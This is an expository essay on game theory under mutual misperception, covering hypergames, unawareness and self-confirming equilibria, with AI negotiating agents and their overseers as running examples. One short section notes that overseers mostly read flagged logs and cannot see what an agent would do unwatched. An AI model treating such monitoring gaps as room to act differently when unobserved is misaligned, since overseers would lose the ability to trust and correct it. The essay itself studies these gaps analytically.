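# Equilibria under mutual misperception in multi-agent AI deployments

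## Games, beliefs and what players observe

Mutual misperception occurs when at least two players in a game each hold a wrong model of the game or of another player. Economists have studied it in markets, contracts and monetary policy. It can also arise among AI agents, their developers and their overseers. Here, an AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts on somebody's behalf, and an overseer is a person, institution or system that watches an agent and can correct or stop it.

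Suppose two companies each send an AI agent to negotiate a supply contract. The buyer's agent assumes the seller's agent is hostile and will exploit whatever it learns, so it withholds its budget and deadline. The seller's agent assumes the same about the buyer's agent and withholds its costs. Each then receives short, evasive messages, which is what a hostile counterpart would send. They sign a worse contract than they could have had. Neither agent would have exploited an open partner, but the transcript contains no evidence of this.

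### The vocabulary of games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A player can be anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a program. A player's beliefs are the probabilities that, together with its payoffs, account for its choices. Saying that an AI agent has beliefs in this sense does not imply any view about its inner life.

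Here is the negotiation as a game in which both agents choose at the same time. The seller's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Buyer's agent: open | Buyer's agent: guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent: open** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Seller's agent: guarded** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a choice that earns a player the most, given what the others do. The best response to an open partner is to be open (3 rather than 2), and the best response to a guarded partner is to be guarded (1 rather than 0). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. This table has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises, one where both are open and one where both are guarded.

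But each agent is wrong about one of the other's payoffs. It believes the other earns 4, not 2, from staying guarded against an open partner. If that were true, the other would do better by being guarded whatever it faced, so the agent's only sensible reply is to be guarded as well. A player's subjective game is the game it believes it is playing, and here each agent's subjective game differs from the true one by a single number. The outcome the agents reach pays 1 to each of them in the true game and in both subjective games. So even an agent that could read the other's payoff off the finished contract would see the number it expected.

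Tables suit simultaneous choices, while game trees suit moves made in order. In a game tree, each branching point is a player's turn to move, each branch is an action, and each end point gives the payoffs. A player may not know which point it has reached, so an information set groups the points it cannot tell apart when its turn comes. For example, if the buyer's agent cannot tell a genuine cost figure from an invented one, both cases are in the same information set.

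A strategy is a complete plan, with an action for every information set at which the player might have to move. Suppose the seller's agent moves first, choosing an open or a guarded message, and the buyer's agent sees the message and replies. The buyer's strategy then has two parts, a reply to an open message and a reply to a guarded one. Given the true payoffs, its best strategy is to match the message it receives. But the seller's agent expects a guarded reply in either case, so it opens guarded, gets the guarded reply it expected, and earns 1 when it could have earned 3. The guarded exchange is on the path, meaning that actual play reaches it. The seller's agent is wrong only about the buyer's reply to an open message, which is off the path.

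### Where correct beliefs are supposed to come from

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, define Nash equilibrium as a situation in which each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others' play, and those beliefs are correct. Rationality explains why players best respond, but correct beliefs need another source. The sources proposed in the literature are reasoning and learning.

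On the reasoning account, players work out the equilibrium before they start, which is possible in some games. A strategy is dominated if another one does better whatever the other players do. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026) describes the case in which players strike out dominated strategies round after round until a single combination remains, which they can then predict. In the standard classroom example, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Nobody should go above 67, and once everybody sees that, nobody should go above 45, and so on down to 0. According to *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), however, the average among real students typically ends up around 30.

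In the negotiation table, reasoning does not even lead to a single answer, because both equilibria are consistent with two fully rational agents who each know that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Levine make the general point that common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee that players coordinate their expectations.

In the learning account, an equilibrium is a point where players stop adjusting to what they have seen because none of them has found anything better to do. Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, illustrate this with rush-hour traffic. No commuter could calculate the rational route choices of millions of others, yet after enough trial and error the side streets are about as slow as the highway and no one gains by switching. *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic* (2020) traces the idea to John Nash's 1950 dissertation, which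 gave a "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium alongside the one based on reasoning. The same paper reports that people rarely play a Nash equilibrium in a one-off game, but that play often, though far from always, moves to one when they can learn and adjust.

According to Fudenberg and Levine, most economists now favour the learning account. Unlike the reasoning account, it requires players to see enough to correct their mistakes. When everybody moves at once, a strategy is just an action, so a player who sees the other's action can work out what any alternative would have earned against it. In a game tree this fails, because players see the moves that were made but not the rest of each other's strategies. Levine and Fudenberg (1993) model this in *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*. Players meet at random, and each observes the actions in its own matches, but not what opponents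 would have done off the path of play or what happened in other matches. *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* makes the related point that repeated play teaches players how others behave only if the signals they receive after each round are informative enough.

A player's feedback is what it observes once the game is over. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, represents feedback by giving players information sets at the end points of the game tree as well as at the points where they move. He requires each player to know at least its own payoff at the end, but not anyone else's payoff or exactly which end point it has reached. With such limited feedback, learning can settle on a self-confirming equilibrium, where each player does the best it can given beliefs that no observation contradicts, though some of those beliefs may be false.

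Agents with good feedback about each other's actions can still be wrong about each other's preferences. In the simultaneous version of the negotiation, both agents predict the other's behaviour correctly and are at a true Nash equilibrium, but they are mistaken about what the other wants. This mistake doesn't make their predictions less accurate as long as neither changes its behaviour, but it would start to matter as soon as one of them considered a change.

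### Uncertainty, misspecification and unawareness

A player's model can fall short of the truth in several ways, which call for different remedies. The mildest is uncertainty, in which the truth is one of several hypotheses the player takes seriously. Suppose the seller's agent assigns 80% probability to "hostile" and 20% to "open with open partners", and the second is true. Its best guess is wrong, but evidence could raise the probability it gives to the right answer.

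None of a misspecified player's hypotheses about how others behave is true, though the player may understand every action in the game. Fudenberg and Levine discuss an example involving fictitious play, a learning rule in which a player tallies the other's past actions, treats the tally as odds on the next one, and best responds. The rule makes sense for someone who believes that the other draws its actions from a fixed distribution. Suppose two players use it in a game where each chooses A or B, and both earn 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose alike. Both begin with a weight of 1 on the other's playing A and about 1.41 on B. Both expect B, so they play A. The tallies become 2 and 1.41, so both expect A and play B. The tallies are then 2 and 2.41, and both play A again. They continue this way forever and earn nothing, while each tally approaches an even split, so each player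 comes to treat the other as something like a tossed coin. An observer would notice within a few rounds that each player switches whenever the other does, but fictitious play cannot represent that pattern. Fudenberg and Levine do not expect real people to keep assuming a fixed distribution once the assumption fails so obviously. When a misspecified learner settles on whichever of its hypotheses fits the data best, the resting point is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

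Unawareness is the lack of a concept. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) compares it with the more familiar conditions of risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a decision maker can list the relevant contingencies and assign them probabilities; under ambiguity, the decision maker can list them but struggles to assign probabilities; under unawareness, some of them have never come to mind. In Schipper's example, the owner of a firm worth $100 a share knows of a possible lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, which a potential buyer has never thought of. The buyer knows of a possible innovation that would raise the price by $20, which has never occurred to the owner. Players can also be unaware of actions. A later paper by Schipper opens with a principal who can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. The agent has three possible actions, but the principal has thought of only two and doesn't realise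 that one is missing.

Being unaware of an event leads to different choices than believing it has probability zero. Someone who gives a lawsuit zero probability will pay nothing for a bet that it happens and close to full price for a bet that it does not. Someone who has never conceived of the lawsuit has no attitude to either bet. Schipper uses this difference as a behavioural definition, in which a player is unaware of an event when the event and its negation are both "null", meaning that what happens in either case makes no difference to the player's preferences.

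Strictly, a player who is unaware of an action that the other side uses is also misspecified, since none of its hypotheses include that action. But seeing the action once ends the unawareness, whereas the fictitious players above stay wrong even though they see everything there is to see.

### What an observation can do to a belief

From here on, unless otherwise stated, an observation "falsifies" a belief only if the belief gave it probability zero. For example, if the seller's agent is certain that its counterpart is hostile and that hostile agents never disclose a budget, a disclosed budget falsifies that belief. If another of the agent's hypotheses allowed for the observation, the agent adopts that one. If none did, the usual rule for updating probabilities cannot be applied, because it would require dividing by zero. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), a formal account of how beliefs change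 as awareness grows, places no constraint on the new beliefs in this last case.

Much more often an observation makes one hypothesis less probable than a rival without ruling it out. Write $H$ for "hostile", $C$ for "open with open partners" and $o$ for what the agent sees. Bayes' rule says

$$\frac{P(H\mid o)}{P(C\mid o)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(C)}\times\frac{P(o\mid H)}{P(o\mid C)}.$$

An agent that assigns an 80% probability to the other agent being hostile has prior odds of 4 to 1. If a hostile agent would disclose its budget one time in ten, as a bluff, and a non-hostile agent would do so six times in ten, then a disclosure changes the odds to 4 to 6 and lowers the probability of hostility to 40%. The belief changes even though the disclosure is consistent with both hypotheses. If both hypotheses give the observation the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief does not change.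 The two guarded agents are in this situation, so even a thousand more evasive messages would not change their beliefs.

An observation can also reveal something the player had never thought of. Suppose the buyer's agent proposes that both sides send their true limits to a neutral program, which reports only whether a deal is possible. If the seller's agent had never considered this action, the proposal adds a branch to that agent's game tree. Schipper distinguishes this kind of discovery, which adds possibilities, from learning, which discards them.

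Bayes' rule covers learning but not how to make room for a newly discovered possibility. One common proposal, "reverse Bayesianism", keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities fixed. If a player with 60% and 40% on two possibilities gives 25% to a newly discovered third, the old ones fall to 45% and 30%, still 3 to 2. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, adopt the rule for a buyer whose contractor can alert her to costs she had not conceived of, but they apply it only to the possibilities that she cannot now exclude. The contractor's choice to speak up is itself evidence about what kind of contractor he is, so his message brings both discovery and learning, as a message from the neutral program would.

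### What agents, developers and overseers see of one another

An AI agent will usually see its own instructions, the other side's messages and the results of its own actions. It will usually not see the other agent's instructions, private reasoning or fallback options. It may also never find out how the contract worked out for its company, in which case it lacks the knowledge of its own payoff that Schipper's model assumes. Many agents also carry no memory from one negotiation to the next. For these agents, the learning account of equilibrium works only if someone else does the learning, perhaps the company that reads the logs and rewrites the instructions, or the developer that trains the next version.

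Developers see far more of their own systems, including the training data, the model's internal parameters, transcripts of tests, and often a written trace of the model's reasoning. However, a developer wants to know the model's strategy, and a test shows only its actions in the situations that testers thought to set up. A developer typically sees only the outward behaviour of a competitor's model and whatever the competitor publishes.

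An overseer mostly works from logs and reports, and often reads closely only the cases a filter or a colleague has flagged. It does not observe what the agent would have done with nobody watching. The agent sees the rules the overseer states and any corrections that reach it. It cannot observe how the overseer would treat it for reporting its own mistake until it has reported one.

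## How theory represents players who see different games

A standard game has one payoff table or game tree, and the theory assumes that every player knows it. Players may hold different information, but they share a list of what could be true. The two guarded negotiators have no shared list, since each is certain of a payoff table that the other would reject. Theorists have two main ways to represent this. A hypergame gives each player its own game. A game with unawareness starts from all physically possible moves and records, at each point of play, which of them the player to move is aware of.

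### Hypergames

Peter Bennett proposed hypergames in 1977 as a tool for analysing conflicts after they happened. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as a collection of games, one per player, each containing the players, actions and preferences as that player perceives them. A player's perception can omit a real element, include one that does not exist, or get a real one wrong. Players rank outcomes rather than assign them numerical payoffs, because the outcomes of real conflicts are hard to quantify precisely.

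Take a new pair of negotiating agents, with outcomes ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) and the seller's rank first. The buyer's agent believes that its counterpart prefers to be open whatever happens:

| The buyer's agent's game | Buyer's agent: open | Buyer's agent: guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent: open** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Seller's agent: guarded** | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The seller's agent in fact prefers to be guarded whatever happens, and it believes that the buyer's agent always prefers to be open:

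| The seller's agent's game | Buyer's agent: open | Buyer's agent: guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent: open** | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Seller's agent: guarded** | 4, 2 | 2, 1 |

Each table has a single equilibrium. In the buyer's table, both agents are open at equilibrium, so the buyer's agent chooses to be open. In the seller's table, the seller's agent is guarded and the buyer's agent is open, so the seller's agent stays guarded. The buyer's agent gets its worst outcome and cannot explain it, because in its table a guarded seller only hurts itself. Bennett called this kind of outcome a strategic surprise.

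The seller's agent sees the move it predicted, but its table is also wrong. The buyer's agent does not always prefer openness and would have been guarded if it had known whom it was facing. The seller's agent doesn't notice its mistake because the buyer's mistake happened to produce the predicted move.

So far neither agent suspects that the other sees a different game, which makes this a first-level hypergame. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player knows that their views may differ and has a picture of the other's game. Suppose the buyer's agent gets hold of the seller's table. It now expects the seller's agent to be guarded and stays guarded itself, and this time the seller's agent is surprised. In a third-level hypergame, a player also has a picture of how the other pictures the games. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at this level, citing evidence that people seldom reason more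 than three levels deep.

A hyper Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's own game. The guarded pair from the first negotiation is in one, because "both guarded" is an equilibrium in both of their mistaken tables. The new pair is not, because "seller guarded, buyer open" is an equilibrium only in the seller's table. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) calls this condition strong and adds a weak one, which requires only that each player's choice belong to some equilibrium of that player's own game. Neither condition requires the tables to be accurate. The new pair satisfies the weak condition, but the two agents' moves belong to different equilibria.

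A player may also entertain several pictures of its opponent at once. Vane and Lehner developed a version of hypergames for this around 2000, with military planning in mind. The survey illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors. One player gives 50% to the possibility that the other cannot play scissors and picks evenly between rock and paper. It gives the remaining 50% to opponents who use all three moves about equally. Its overall forecast is then roughly 41% rock, 42% paper and 17% scissors. Paper is the best reply, and earns about 0.25 a round if a win counts 1 and a loss −1. Vane adds a weight $g$ for the fear of being outguessed, which shifts the calculation towards the worst case:

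$$(1-g)\times 0.25 + g\times(-1).$$

Once $g$ exceeds about 0.2, this is negative, and the player does better by mixing its three moves evenly, which earns 0 on average against any opponent.

### Trees of different richness

Separate tables work well when everybody moves once and at the same time, but they are clumsy when one player can change what another has in mind partway through the game. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) handles this with a family of trees. The richest tree contains all physically possible moves, and pruning its branches gives poorer trees. One tree is richer than another if it contains all of the other's points and more. At each point where a player moves, the player has an information set, as in an ordinary game tree, but this set may lie in a poorer tree than the one being played. It therefore represents both what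 the player can tell apart and what the player has thought of.

Their example is about two people choosing a concert. Call them Ann and Ben, and put Ann's payoff first:

| | Ben: Bach | Ben: Stravinsky | Ben: Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Bach** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann: Mozart** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Ben has never heard of the Mozart concert, and Ann first decides whether to tell him about it. If she tells him, Mozart is his best choice whichever concert she picks, so she goes too and earns 2. If she doesn't, Ben's information set lies in a smaller tree, which contains only the four combinations of Bach and Stravinsky and leaves out Ann's decision whether to tell him.

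Ben's information set at the point in the rich tree where Ann has kept quiet shows what Ann believes he believes. This set lies in the small tree, so Ann knows that Ben sees a choice between two concerts. Ann's information set in the small tree shows what Ben believes about her. It also lies in the small tree, so Ben thinks that Ann sees two concerts and that she thinks the same of him. Ann can follow this whole chain of beliefs, but Ben cannot formulate what she has in mind.

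Whether Ann should tell Ben depends on what she thinks he will do in his small game. If she keeps quiet and goes to Bach, she earns 3 if he goes there too and 0 if he doesn't. That is better than a sure 2 only if she thinks he will choose Bach with a probability above two thirds. She can't infer much about his choice from his game, since both concerts are reasonable choices in it.

Deleting the Mozart concert from Ben's options is not enough to represent his unawareness of it. Heifetz and colleagues show this by changing the story so that Ben knows about the concert, but it is in a distant town and he needs Ann's car to get there. If Ann keeps the car, Ben can reason that she has turned down a sure payoff of 2, so she must be hoping for the 3 at Bach. He goes to Bach, and she gets her 3. In both stories Ben cannot go to the Mozart concert, but he can draw a conclusion from Ann's choice only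 if he knows about the concert. When he is unaware of it, he can't infer anything from her silence because he doesn't know she had anything to tell him.

Game theorists call this kind of reasoning forward induction. It uses a player's past moves as clues to their later ones. Heifetz and colleagues build it into their solution concept, extensive-form rationalizability, in which players hold beliefs that make sense of the others' moves whenever such beliefs are possible. They prefer this to an equilibrium concept because any gain in awareness comes as a surprise, and players can hardly have a settled convention for responding to it.

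Foo and Schipper (2026) set out the conditions that connect the players' game trees in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*. At each point a player has one tree in mind, because a player unsure which of two trees is right could combine them into a richer one. A player cannot think it has an action that it does not have. A player also expects to keep its current view of the game, so it never foresees its own discoveries. If players remember what they knew and did, their awareness can grow during play but never shrink. An AI agent that loses the early messages of a long conversation would violate this last condition.

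Under these conditions, a player may be unable to write down its whole strategy before the game starts. Ben, for example, cannot plan what he would do if he heard about the Mozart concert. Foo and Schipper therefore treat a strategy as a list of what the player would do in each possible state of mind. Ann can hold beliefs about Ben's whole list, while Ben at first has access to only part of it.

### Views of views

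Two other frameworks cover much of the same ground. Yossi Feinberg's *Games with Unawareness* (2020) represents a situation as a collection of ordinary games: the game as Alice sees it, the game as she thinks Bob sees it, the game as she thinks Bob thinks she sees it, and so on. This makes beliefs about beliefs explicit and extends to repeated games, though Heifetz and colleagues object that even an ordinary game tree then needs infinitely many copies. In Feinberg's extended Nash equilibrium, each player best responds, in the game it perceives, to what it expects the other to do in the game it thinks the other perceives. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007), by Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, describes the game from every player's point of view at every point of the tree. In their generalized Nash equilibrium, a player has a separate strategy for each game it might believe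 is the true one, and each strategy must be a best response if that game is the true one. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists by constructing a standard game whose Nash equilibria match the generalized ones one for one. Rêgo and Halpern's *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) extends the approach to sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept that also requires sensible choices at points that equilibrium play never reaches. Schipper doubts that any of these solution concepts should be called an equilibrium when a single round of play can reveal a move that was missing from a player's view of the game.

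Feinberg's first example shows what a mistake about the other's view can cost, even when both players know the whole game:

| | Bob: b1 | Bob: b2 | Bob: b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: a1** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Alice: a2** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Alice: a3** | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

The only equilibrium of this game is a2 and b1, which pays 2 to each player. But Alice thinks Bob doesn't know about a3. If a3 didn't exist, a1 and b2 would be an equilibrium and the best outcome for both, so she expects Bob to play b2 and plans to play a3 for a payoff of 4. Bob knows about a3 and knows that Alice thinks he doesn't. He works out that she will play a3, so he plays b3. Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1. All of Bob's beliefs are correct, but he earns less than he would have if Alice had known that he knew about a3.

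The same kind of mistake can also help the players. In Feinberg's second example, two players play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 3. Both know that defection is possible, but each thinks the other has never thought of it. Each also expects that a single defection would reveal the option and lead to mutual defection from then on. So each plans to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, for a total of $9\times2+3=21$. Both defect in the tenth round, which surprises them both, and finish with 18. If each had known from the start that the other knew about defection, then by the standard analysis they would have defected in every round and earned nothing.

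### Is unawareness just probability zero?

A sceptic might say that none of this formalism is necessary, because a modeller could give every player the full game tree and have each player assign probability zero to anything it hasn't thought of.

*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) gives one answer, based on logic. It builds on a symmetry principle that someone is aware of an event exactly when they are aware of its opposite. Probability has no such symmetry, which is why the earlier bets on a lawsuit could distinguish the two conditions.

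The other answer is about behaviour. Heifetz and colleagues describe a decision maker who must choose the policy, 0 or 1, that matches the state. A wrong choice lowers her payoff and her expert adviser's by 1 each. The expert sees the state and can say only "0" or "1". A false recommendation lowers the expert's payoff by a further 10, so the expert has a strong incentive to be truthful. The state is 1, and the expert says "1".

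Suppose the decision maker knew that state 1 was possible but gave it probability zero. The recommendation surprises her, and she looks for an explanation. No sensible expert would pay 10 to mislead her, so she concludes that the state is 1 and switches to policy 1. Because she could name state 1, she could also have prepared for it, for example by leaving instructions to switch if the expert said "1".

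Now suppose that she has never thought of state 1. She has no other state to consider, so she concludes that the expert has behaved irrationally. She stays with policy 0, and both of them lose 1. Similarly, an overseer who has never thought of some kind of failure could treat an AI agent's accurate warning about it as a malfunction.

Nothing guarantees that the odd recommendation would make her think of state 1, though the sceptic can reply that it ought to. Heifetz and colleagues point out that she might instead imagine a state in which the expert's interests oppose hers. That would also explain the recommendation, and she would again stay with policy 0.

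The sceptic is right about many simpler cases. If the state is 0, the expert says "0" and both versions of the decision maker choose policy 0. The two models differ only when the player meets something it cannot explain within its view of the game, or faces a choice that depends on the missing event, such as a bet. In a game with one simultaneous round, no player can react to a surprise. Feinberg shows that such games translate into ordinary games of incomplete information, although his equilibrium makes narrower predictions than the standard equilibrium of the translated game. Probability zero is therefore a reasonable shortcut for a single sealed bid, but a poor one for an agent and an overseer who exchange messages, since a message can bring up something the recipient had never considered.

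### Knowing that something is missing

Awareness of unawareness falls between full awareness and plain unawareness. A player in this state knows that something is missing but not what it is. Halpern and Rêgo allow for a player who realises that another player may have moves that the first player cannot name. The natural way to represent this is to add a placeholder branch to the first player's tree, labelled "something else", with a payoff based on that player's guess about how things would turn out. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) compares this method to that of chess programs, which cannot search to the end of the game and so stop after some number of moves and estimate the value of the position reached.

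Suppose a buyer's agent can sign a contract now, worth 2, or make a counter-offer. It can think of two replies to the counter-offer, one worth 4 and one worth 1, and considers them equally likely. The counter-offer is then worth 2.5 on average, so the agent should make it. But suppose the agent also assigns a 30% probability to a reply it has not thought of, and guesses that such a reply would be worth −1. The value of the counter-offer falls to $0.7\times2.5+0.3\times(-1)=1.45$, and signing now is better. The decision depends on the agent's guess about the value of a reply it cannot describe. If it had guessed 1 instead of −1, the counter-offer would have been slightly better than signing.

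The placeholder matches no physical move, so the player's tree is no longer a pruned copy of the richest tree. To accommodate it, Heifetz and colleagues need the more general version of their framework that they also use for players who imagine things that aren't there.

People show awareness of unawareness when they include a clause for unforeseen events in a contract, as in Feinberg's third example. Alice, a baker, has agreed to deliver to Bob's coffee shop on Monday for a price of 5. Baking and delivering costs her 4 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, and the goods are worth 7 to Bob on Monday and 3 on Tuesday. If she is late, he pays 2, or the full 5 if something unforeseen prevented her from delivering on time. On Monday morning Bob notices roadworks that give her van a 50% chance of not getting through, but Alice is unaware of them.

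If Bob calls Alice, she can invoke the clause, wait until Tuesday and earn $5-2=3$, while Bob gets $3-5=-2$. If he says nothing, she sets out. Half the time the delivery succeeds and Bob gains 2. The other half, the goods are ruined, Alice has to bake again and Bob loses 2. Each of them averages 0, so Bob keeps quiet, which leaves him 2 better off and Alice 3 worse off than if he had called. The clause protects Alice against events that neither party could list, but it also gives Bob a reason not to tell her when one of them occurs.

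### Hypergames and language models

Few people have applied hypergames to AI agents built on language models. Trencsenyi and colleagues found 380 works by searching for "hypergame theory", in a version of their survey with counts up to April 2026. They kept 49 in which the hypergame affects what an agent does, rather than only helping an outside analyst. Cybersecurity is the largest field, and much of that work studies decoys and other ways to mislead attackers. Nearly half of the 49 are purely theoretical. Fifteen tested a working system in realistic simulations, and nine of those used simplified forms of the theory.

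Only "a handful" of the 49 involve language models. The survey describes work on whether language-model agents reason as people do in guessing games, and on detecting coalitions from what agents write to one another. Two of the three papers it cites on these topics are by the survey's authors. The search would have missed any study of how AI agents model one another that does not use the word "hypergame". Still, the search found very little evidence on whether hypergames predict the behaviour of language-model agents better than ordinary games do.

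*Hypergame Rationalisability*, from December 2025, addresses the lack of a common formal language for hypergames, which the survey also notes. Trencsenyi defines a small logic-based language and a program called the "umpire". Given the true game and the players' moves, the umpire generates the subjective games that each player might have had in mind and keeps those in which the moves form a strong or weak hyper Nash equilibrium.

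Trencsenyi first applies this approach to mutual cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, which standard theory rules out for self-interested players. Each player has one of four attitudes (selfish, altruistic, hostile or cooperative) and ascribes one of the four to the other player. Cooperation is an equilibrium only when each player's own attitude and the one they ascribe to the other are both altruistic or cooperative. That leaves four possible pairs of attitudes per player and sixteen combinations for the two players. All sixteen explain the outcome equally well, so an observer who sees two agents cooperate once cannot tell which is correct.

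His other case is the fall of France in 1940, which Bennett and a colleague analysed in 1979. The French command considered German attacks on the Maginot line and in the north, but not through the Ardennes. In the French game, reinforcing the north was a sound choice. In the full German game, attacking through the Ardennes is Germany's best move against an army in the north, but a poor one if the French counter-attack there. The Ardennes attack is not part of any equilibrium that the umpire can use. The umpire finds only one explanation for the German choice, which is that Germany believed France could only reinforce the north. This agrees with the 1979 analysis, which assumed that the Germans had intelligence about French plans. However, the model represents this knowledge of French plans as a belief about which options France had.

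In both cases Trencsenyi knew the outcome in advance and asked which beliefs would explain it. No people or AI agents took part, so he could not check the recovered beliefs against those of actual players. The language covers only two players who each move once, and he leaves larger groups, repeated play and belief revision for future work.

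## Mistaken beliefs that play never contradicts

Whether a player's mistaken belief lasts depends on what the player sees after acting on it. In a self-confirming equilibrium, mistaken beliefs can survive any number of repetitions of the game because the resulting play never produces evidence against them.

### The definition

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) relaxes one of the two conditions for a Nash equilibrium. Players still best respond to their beliefs, but those beliefs have to be correct only along the path of play.

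Write $s_i$ for player $i$'s strategy, $s_{-i}$ for everyone else's strategies, $\mu_i$ for what player $i$ believes about them, and $u_i$ for its expected payoff. Leaving randomisation aside, the strategies form a self-confirming equilibrium if every player has a belief $\mu_i$ such that

1. $u_i(s_i,\mu_i)\ge u_i(s_i',\mu_i)$ for every alternative strategy $s_i'$, and
2. $\mu_i$ agrees with $s_{-i}$ at every information set that play actually reaches.

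Nash equilibrium demands agreement at every information set, whether play reaches it or not. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore also self-confirming.

In the supply negotiation where the seller's agent moves first, the buyer's agent has four strategies, because it can reply in two ways to each of two messages. A guarded reply to a guarded message rules out two of them. The remaining two are "always be guarded", which the seller's agent believes the buyer's agent is using, and "match the message", which the buyer's agent is actually using. The seller's agent can't tell these apart if it only ever opens with guarded messages.

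Pierpaolo Battigalli had proposed a more general version in 1987, under the name conjectural equilibrium. He gave each player a feedback function, which assigns to each end point of the game the message that the player receives there. In Fudenberg and Levine's original version, the message identifies the end point, so a player sees every move that was made. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of information feedback and selfconfirming equilibrium*, work with the general case. If $F_i(s_i,s_{-i})$ is the message player $i$ gets when everyone follows these strategies, then the strategies it cannot tell apart from the true ones are

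$$\{\,s_{-i}' : F_i(s_i,s_{-i}')=F_i(s_i,s_{-i})\,\}.$$

The second condition now requires player $i$'s belief to assign probability 1 to this set. The set depends on $s_i$, so a player's own behaviour affects what it can learn. Many economists now use the two names interchangeably.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proposed a closely related idea, subjective equilibrium, in 1993. Fudenberg and Levine considered large populations whose members meet at random, so nobody has a reason to influence a particular partner's future behaviour. Kalai and Lehrer's players face the same partners throughout a repeated game, and each chooses a plan for the whole game. The plan must be best given the player's beliefs, and those beliefs must assign the right probabilities to how the game will actually unfold. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if the player departed from its plan.

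### When the outcome is still a Nash outcome

Play can reach a Nash equilibrium outcome even when players hold false beliefs off the path. Fudenberg and Levine report in their 2009 survey that any self-confirming equilibrium of a two-player game produces the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium, provided that everyone in the same role shares the same beliefs. In the guarded negotiation, for example, we can replace the buyer's true strategy with the one the seller's agent believes in, "always be guarded". This changes only the reply to an open message, which nobody sends, so the buyer's agent loses nothing. The seller's belief is now correct, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. An outsider who saw only the finished negotiations therefore could not tell whether the buyer's agent was closed to cooperation or the seller's agent only believed it was.

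With three players the substitution can fail, because two of them may hold conflicting beliefs about the third. Fudenberg and Levine discuss an example from earlier work by Fudenberg and David Kreps, which can be retold with two firms that share a contract paying each of them 1. The first firm can end the contract, and if it doesn't, the second can. If either ends it, an arbitrator awards 3 to one firm and 0 to the other, without knowing which of them ended it. Each firm expects the arbitrator to favour the other. Both therefore keep the contract, so the arbitrator never rules and neither firm sees anything that contradicts its belief.

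No Nash equilibrium has this outcome. Let $q$ be the true probability that the arbitrator favours the first firm. With correct beliefs, the first firm keeps the contract only if $3q\le1$, so $q$ is at most one third. The second firm keeps it only if $3(1-q)\le1$, so $q$ is at least two thirds.

The problem arises partly because the arbitrator can't tell which firm ended the contract. Self-confirming equilibria again have Nash outcomes when players can always identify who left the path (games with "observed deviators") and each role has a single belief that treats different opponents' choices as independent. The 1993 paper also claimed a more general theorem, which relied on a condition called consistency. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to that theorem and proved a corrected version with a stricter condition, but the result for observed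 deviators still holds.

The firms' disagreement can also disappear if they know the arbitrator's payoffs. If the arbitrator gains by favouring the second firm no matter who ended the contract, both firms can work out that the arbitrator will do so, and the second firm will end the contract. But if the better award for the arbitrator depends on who ended the contract, the firms can still disagree about the award, because they can disagree about who the arbitrator would think ended it. Eddie Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine built reasoning from other players' payoffs into a stricter concept, rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium.

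Even two-player games can have non-Nash outcomes when many agents fill each role and hold different beliefs. Suppose some sellers' agents start with a guarded message and earn 1, while others start with an open one and earn 3, all against buyers that match the message they receive. The guarded agents have never seen a reply to an open message, and the open agents don't share what they have seen, so the guarded agents don't learn that an open message would earn more. This is a heterogeneous self-confirming equilibrium, and it would end if the sellers pooled their transcripts.

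Fudenberg and Levine showed that self-confirming equilibrium still rules out trade based purely on speculation, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because the losing side will notice its losses.

### What coarser feedback adds

So far the players have seen every move that was made, but many players see less. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, bidders may learn the winning bid and who made it, but not the losing bids. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, distinguish three grades of feedback. A player may see the end point itself, only what everybody received, or only what it received itself. At each coarser grade, the player can tell fewer end points apart. Any belief that fitted the finer feedback still fits, and others may fit too, so the set of self-confirming equilibria either stays the same or grows.

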